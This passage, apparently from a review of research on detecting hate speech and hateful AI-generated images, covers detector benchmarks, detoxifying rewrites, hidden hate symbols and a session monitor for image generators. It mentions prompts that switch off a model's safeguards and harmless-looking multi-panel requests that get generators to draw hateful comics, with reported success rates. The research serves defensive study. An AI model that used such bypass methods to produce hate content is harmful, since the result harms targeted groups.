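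The labels are also doubtful. T5-base made 20 errors on the election tweets, but He and colleagues judged that half of these were labelling mistakes in the dataset. One was a tweet accusing Donald Trump of money laundering, which the annotators had labelled non-toxic. Reasonable people could agree with the annotators here. The researchers checked only the errors, so they would have missed any wrong labels that the model reproduced.

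On the election tweets, prompt tuning T5-small took 6 minutes and reached 71% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model took 100 minutes and reached 62%. The test set had only 118 tweets, so the difference in accuracy amounts to 11 tweets. Prompt tuning failed with GPT-2 medium on HateXplain, where the model flagged almost nothing and had an F1 score of 0.016.

### Finding and rewriting toxic words

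The second task was to find the words that make a comment toxic. Earlier systems labelled each word. He and colleagues instead trained a prompt that makes the model copy the comment without its toxic words, and a simple program then compares the two versions. If the model changes "What a stupid plan" to "What a plan", the toxic part is "stupid".

The score is calculated by character. For example, if human annotators marked "stupid plan" (11 characters) and the model marked only "stupid" (6), precision would be 1, recall 6/11 and F1 about 0.71. T5-large had an average F1 of 0.643 over 1,991 comments, compared with 0.640 for SPAN-BERT, the best earlier system. The difference was not significant in the paper's statistical test (p = 0.936).

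Their stronger claim is about speed. Tuning the prompt took 838 seconds, while training SPAN-BERT took 3,334. However, they trained SPAN-BERT for 100 passes through the data and the prompt for only five, so each pass took about five times as long with prompt tuning. It is unclear whether SPAN-BERT needed all 100 passes. A better comparison is with fine-tuning T5-large itself for the same number of passes as the prompt. This took longer than prompt tuning and scored slightly lower, at 0.628.

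This method was also fragile. When the researchers altered the spelling of toxic words in 100 comments, the results got worse for 38 of them. Similar changes had hardly affected the classifier.

For the third task, the model had to rewrite a toxic sentence politely and keep its meaning. It was trained on pairs of toxic sentences and polite versions written by people. On the larger of two datasets, with 2,388 test sentences, T5-large cut the average Perspective score from 0.775 to 0.213. DetoxBART, an existing model already fine-tuned for this task, reached 0.180, and the human versions averaged 0.166. On the smaller dataset, which had only 886 training pairs, T5-large got no lower than 0.396, compared with 0.242 for DetoxBART.

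He and colleagues argue that their method preserves meaning better. On the larger dataset, its rewrites scored 0.916 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.862 for DetoxBART. But a sentence that the model leaves unchanged scores 1, and the human rewrites scored only 0.828, so a high score can mean that the model changed too little. Of the 88 rewrites that still had a toxicity score above 0.7, 52 were copies of the original. Perspective can also miss insults that contain no rude words, so its scores can understate how toxic the rewrites are.

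### HateBench: hate written by machines

Detectors trained on human posts may have to recognise hate speech that language models write in bulk. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The researchers asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative texts about 34 identity groups, sometimes using prompts that switch off a model's safeguards. Three of the authors labelled the results by hand. Excluding refusals, there were 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. Nine in ten of the hateful texts came from models with their safeguards switched off.

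Eight detectors then classified the texts. The best was TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, and Perspective scored 0.821. All eight did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older GPT-3.5, though by very different amounts. Here are the four with the highest overall scores:

| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
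| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate from newer models, but in their results Perspective's errors on GPT-4's texts were mostly false alarms. It classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly, down from 81.5% for GPT-3.5, which means it wrongly flagged about 390 of 726. Given its overall score, it must have caught nearly all of the 321 hateful texts, roughly 98%. The likely cause of the false alarms is profanity, which GPT-4 used in 53% of its harmless texts, sometimes to praise a group, and GPT-3.5 used in 17%.

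The trend from older to newer models is also based on just one pair of models, both now obsolete. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that deliberate rewording could get most machine-written hate past the detectors.

### Written rules, examples and small models in 2026

Written instructions now work far better than they did with T5. Paschalides and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a definition of hate speech without training it further, and it scored 0.976 on HateCheck. Anyone who can pay for such a model needs a tuned prompt much less. Yet it scored only 0.682 on MHS, well below the small DistilBERT model trained on that dataset's labels. Without such labels, even a capable model can't reliably match a particular group of annotators' judgments about what counts as hate speech.

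Giving a language model the definition behind a dataset's labels does not reliably improve its agreement with them. In 28 comparisons, Paschalides and colleagues found that adding the definition significantly improved agreement eight times and reduced it eight times. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar with reclaimed slurs. None of the eight language-model systems they tested on 300 posts reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

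Detailed rules did help in a test on the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts using the platform's own categories. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The results may differ from the previous ones because these annotators applied the same policy that the models received, whereas the labels in older datasets may never have closely matched their published definitions.

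Majumdar and colleagues also tried showing the models past decisions instead of rules. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each violation, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of these posts broke the rules, so small differences in score mean little. The violations included nudity and violence as well as hate. Using examples made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to run.

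Examples that closely resembled the post under review led to worse results, because the models flagged too much. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found the opposite for Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability instead of writing text. Jev picked the right outcome for 29% of sentences when given Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules, and for 52% when also given the five most similar past cases. The results may differ because Mazzoni and Failla's similar cases could be harmless or harmful, while all the similar examples in the Bluesky test were violations. On a set of tweets, however, similar cases made Laya, an open model of the same type, worse at telling offensive posts from harmless ones.

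Jev, a small model, came within 1.6 points of GPT-6 Sol on HateCheck at about 3% of the cost. Models built for AI safety did badly on Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations, scored 0.24 on the random posts even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, while the general model it is based on scored 0.44.

Most of these tests contain far more hate than a real platform does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. The T5-base model tuned by He and colleagues wrongly flagged about 27% of harmless texts on average. At those rates, the model would flag about 250 tweets correctly and 26,600 wrongly out of 100,000. The true ratio would be better because ordinary tweets are easier to recognize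 as harmless than the harmless texts in hate datasets, but Tonneau and colleagues found the same problem when they measured it directly. No threshold gave any detector both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate only by flagging many harmless tweets.

The detectors were better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so human moderators could start there. In a simulation, as many moderators as Twitter reported having would have cut users' exposure to hate by about a quarter. Cutting it by 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

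## Moderating hateful images made by AI, 2024–2026

A text detector trained on one collection often does badly on another, and image detectors have the same weakness. Many image detectors were trained on photographs but now also have to check AI-generated images. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects the detectors' performance.

The researchers used 158 search phrases to collect pictures from LAION-5B, a huge index of images on the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three authors labelled the pictures as safe or unsafe using 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy, including hate, violence, sexual content, politics and spam. They agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). After they dropped unclear pictures, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were labelled unsafe.

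The researchers tested eight detectors, five of which cover hate. All five had lower F1 scores for hate on the AI-generated pictures:

| Detector | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open classifier trained on photographs | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4V | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model | 0.351 | 0.178 |
| CISPA's filter from *Unsafe Diffusion* | 0.320 | 0.225 |
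| LLaVA, an open vision-language model | 0.227 | 0.169 |

Part of the drop may come from the mix of images, since F1 falls when hateful images are rarer, even if a detector's error rates stay the same. The drop is also not universal. Over all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored 0.712 on real images and 0.707 on AI-generated ones. In the sexual category, CISPA's filter, which was trained only on AI-generated images, did better on those than on real ones.

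Of the two best hate detectors, Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%.

Qu and colleagues suspected that painterly styles and grids of small pictures were confusing the detectors. To test this, they took 17 violent or sexual photographs that the detectors had classified correctly and made 153 altered versions, some in the style of an oil painting and others as grids. The detectors generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The style and layout probably caused these errors, since the altered versions had the same content as the originals, but the test used only 17 photographs and none from the hate category.

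The researchers also fine-tuned LLaVA on their labelled images to create PerspectiveVision. It had an F1 score of 0.844 on held-out images from the same collection, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside collections its lead was much smaller, with an average score of about 0.81 compared with 0.79 for GPT-4V.

A model can also recognise what a picture shows but fail to judge it unsafe. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested eight vision-language models on 75 unsafe concepts. One version of LLaVA identified the concept in 93% of the pictures but correctly judged only 37% as unsafe. Open models also judged the same concept less reliably in pictures than in words. The researchers narrowed this gap with further training that rewarded correct answers about pictures.

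### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer image generators can write legible text, so they can put a slur on a sign or a T-shirt. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), a project from CISPA's SPRINT-ML Lab, introduced a test for this problem called ToxicBench, which combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words.

Filters designed for pictures did poorly. Across five generators, Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught between 27% and 46% of the images, and CISPA's 2023 filter caught 6% to 16%. Extracting the text with character-recognition software and passing it to a toxicity detector worked better. This method caught 91% of the images from FLUX, the generator that spelled best, but only 50% of those from SDXL, an older model. A small spelling mistake can defeat the software even when people can still read the slur. Some of the misses may be harmless,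 though, because the count appears to include every picture made from an offensive prompt, even if the word was illegible.

Checking the prompt instead also misses some cases, because some phrases are offensive only in context. On a hospital sign, "yellow fever" means the disease, but next to certain people it can be a sexual remark about their ethnicity.

Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to change the generator itself. Their first method retrained the part of Stable Diffusion 3 that converts prompts into embeddings, so that an offensive word would have nearly the same embedding as a harmless substitute. The evidence for it is mixed. On their own measure, based on the closest match to the requested word, offensive words changed by about two letters and harmless ones by less than one. But on a simpler measure of how many of the right letters appeared, the method damaged harmless words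 more than offensive ones, with scores falling from 90 to 60 for harmless words and from 93 to 69 for offensive ones.

For the version they presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Kumar and colleagues trained the generator on pairs of pictures that are identical except for the word, which is offensive in one and harmless in the other. In the CISPA news item *Memes Without Hate Speech*, Koltermann (2026) reports that this training changes only a few of the model's layers and does not reduce image quality.

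### Messages hidden in a scene

Some AI-generated pictures are optical illusions that show a forest or a ruined building close up and a slur or a hate symbol from a distance. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined 62 hateful messages with 30 scenes to produce 1,860 pictures. Three members of the team judged that 1,571 of them conveyed the message. In 1,031 it was obvious at once, and in the other 540 they saw it only after blurring or shrinking the picture.

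Every test picture was hateful, so the "accuracy" the paper reports is the same as recall. The best of six moderation classifiers, Q16, flagged 20.9% of the hidden slurs and slogans and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. Services from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI flagged at most 2%. The best of nine vision-language models flagged 10.2% of the slurs and slogans and 9.0% of the symbols.

GPT-4o flagged all 62 messages when they appeared openly, but only 2% to 3% of the illusions. The researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the messages, so its perfect score means little, and Google's Gemini 2 is a fairer comparison. Gemini 2 flagged 87% of the slurs and slogans and 90% of the symbols when they appeared openly, but only 3% and 4% when they were hidden in illusions.

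The models failed to detect the messages rather than misjudging them. When Qu and colleagues hid plain digits in 260 pictures, every model identified fewer than one in ten.

The researchers blame the image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into an embedding. In many of the open models they tested, the encoder is a version of CLIP. Its embeddings of the illusions clustered by scene, regardless of the hidden message, and were closer to a description of the scene than to the message. Qu and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures surface detail but misses the larger pattern. They suggest this is partly because the captions in CLIP's training data describe whatever is most obvious in a picture.

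Their remedy supports this explanation better than the clusters do. Blurring each picture and then increasing its contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The models were unchanged, so the surface detail must have been interfering with detection.

These figures don't show whether blurring also makes harmless pictures look hateful. The researchers did include harmless illusions when they trained a separate classifier. It was right 94% of the time when they retrained all of CLIP, and at most 64% when they left CLIP unchanged. The same hidden messages probably appeared in both the training and the test pictures, which would inflate the 94% figure.

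In July 2026, two researchers at Leiden University tested harmless look-alikes more carefully. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, kept the messages in their test pictures out of the training set. Their system works in four steps:

1. It makes six altered versions of a picture, for example with stronger contrast, with only the outlines, or heavily blurred.
2. It alters every entry in a library of known slurs, symbols and digits in the same way.
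3. It compares the matching versions and gives more weight to those that seem most informative for this picture.
4. A separate classifier uses the weighted versions to decide whether the picture is harmful.

The system caught 95.9% of the hateful illusions and accepted 90.6% of the illusions that hid a digit. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 93.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Single filters such as blurring reached at most about 60%, because filters that revealed more hate also caused more false alarms. These results cast doubt on the simpler remedy of using a single filter, although Chen and Soydaner did not test that remedy with GPT-4o.

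The system wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless illusions, which would be too high a rate for automatic removal. It also needs a library of known messages, and it did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. All the harmless test pictures contained hidden digits, so the system's false-positive rate on ordinary pictures is unknown.

### Stories told across several pictures

In all these tests, the detector judged a single picture. Recent generators can keep the same characters and setting throughout a conversation, which makes it easy to produce a comic. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) examines whether a series of pictures can convey hate that no single picture contains. A Nazi children's book used this technique in 1936, pairing two fairly ordinary before-and-after scenes to accuse a Jewish lawyer of growing rich by ruining his clients.

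The researchers collected 4,151 posts from /pol/ over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators kept only those that told a story in at least two steps and demeaned a group or endorsed harm to it. After excluding nine stories about the sexual abuse of minors, they had 55 left. Of these, 22 attack Black people, 12 East Asians and 9 Jews. Five are cruel distortions of children's stories.

The researchers rewrote each of the 55 stories as two to five requests for pictures, each describing a seemingly ordinary scene. They prepared every story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, which made 330 configurations. They ran each configuration three times on each of five generators from Google and OpenAI, for 4,950 sessions.

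If a generator refused a request, the researchers repeated it once. They counted a session as failed if any picture was still missing. Two annotators judged whether each of the 4,717 completed sets conveyed a hateful message, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 95.2% of the sets. The last column below combines the failure rate with the share of sets judged hateful.

| Generator | Failed sessions | Hateful share of completed sets | English only | Chinese only | Hateful sets as a share of all sessions |
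|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 92.9% |

GPT Image 2 had the highest rate of hateful stories among completed sets, but it also failed to complete sets most often, so Gemini 3.1 Image produced slightly more hateful stories overall.

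The two older generators look safer only because they often drew meaningless characters instead of Chinese text, and many stories depend on a written line, such as a speech bubble. In English, the older generators did about as well as the newer ones.

Leng and colleagues found that the services' safeguards rarely stopped a conversation because of what its pictures meant together. The researchers wrote every request to look harmless, so the results do not show how often a less careful user would succeed.

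### Why detectors miss the stories

The researchers tested detectors on 969 hateful sets from the three newer generators and 990 harmless ones. They made each harmless story by changing a hateful one as little as possible, keeping the setting and most of the characters. A detector therefore could not succeed just by flagging every picture of a particular minority.

Some detectors accept only one image, so the researchers joined the panels into a single tall picture for them. Others received the panels separately and in order.

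| Detector | Input | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | separate panels | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | joined panels | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| Q16 | joined panels | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | separate panels | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | joined panels | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | separate panels | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard | joined panels | 0.0% | 0.0% |

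The dedicated safety detectors (Q16, OpenAI's tool, Llama Guard and LlavaGuard) did much worse than the best general models. Joining the panels did not cause the failures, since Gemini's recall was nearly the same either way (66.7% and 67.5%). Gemini Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku are the small, cheap models in their families, so larger models might well catch more.

Models have similar trouble combining a single picture with a text. In 34% of the errors on *VLSU*, a test of safety judgements about such pairs, the models had classified the picture and the text correctly when judging them separately.

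### Checking the session or the finished story

The company that runs an image generator can read the whole conversation. Leng and colleagues placed a monitor between the user and the generator. Before each new picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite checks whether all the requests so far combine into something hateful. If they do, the monitor blocks the newest request and ends the session.

The monitor caught 107 of 110 hateful sequences (97.3%) and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.82%). In a second test, the user supplied the first picture and the monitor examined it together with the requests. Recall was 92.6%, with no false alarms on 990 harmless sets.

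A social network usually has only the finished pictures. For this case, the researchers had Gemini describe the story before judging it. With joined panels, this raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and cut the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. Gemini could evidently follow many of the stories it had missed when it had to answer immediately.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets. Its recall rose from 25.9% to 78.9%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 0.4% to 5.9%. The training sets came from 30 of the 55 stories. On the other 25, recall was 76.7% and the false-positive rate was 7.1%, so the gain in recall extended to stories outside the training data.

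In the first test, 107 of the monitor's 109 flags were correct, but half of the sequences were hateful. Suppose instead that one session in 1,000 is hateful, about a third of the share that Tonneau and colleagues found among tweets. Out of 100,000 sessions:

- 100 are hateful, and the monitor flags 97 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1.82% of them, or 1,818.
- It flags 1,915 sessions in all, and 97 / 1,915, or about 5%, are hateful.

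The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is based on just two mistakes, so the true rate for similar stories could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. Across that range, the share of correct flags would fall from about a third to less than 2%.

False alarms should be rarer on a real service, where few harmless requests would resemble hateful stories as closely as those in the test did. But the harmless stories in the test were simply pleasant. A history teacher's comic about segregation, which shows racism to condemn it, would be harder to classify correctly.

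If the 1.82% rate held, a service that ended every flagged session would cut off about 19 innocent users for each hateful one. It could instead let the session continue and withhold the finished story until a person had reviewed it.
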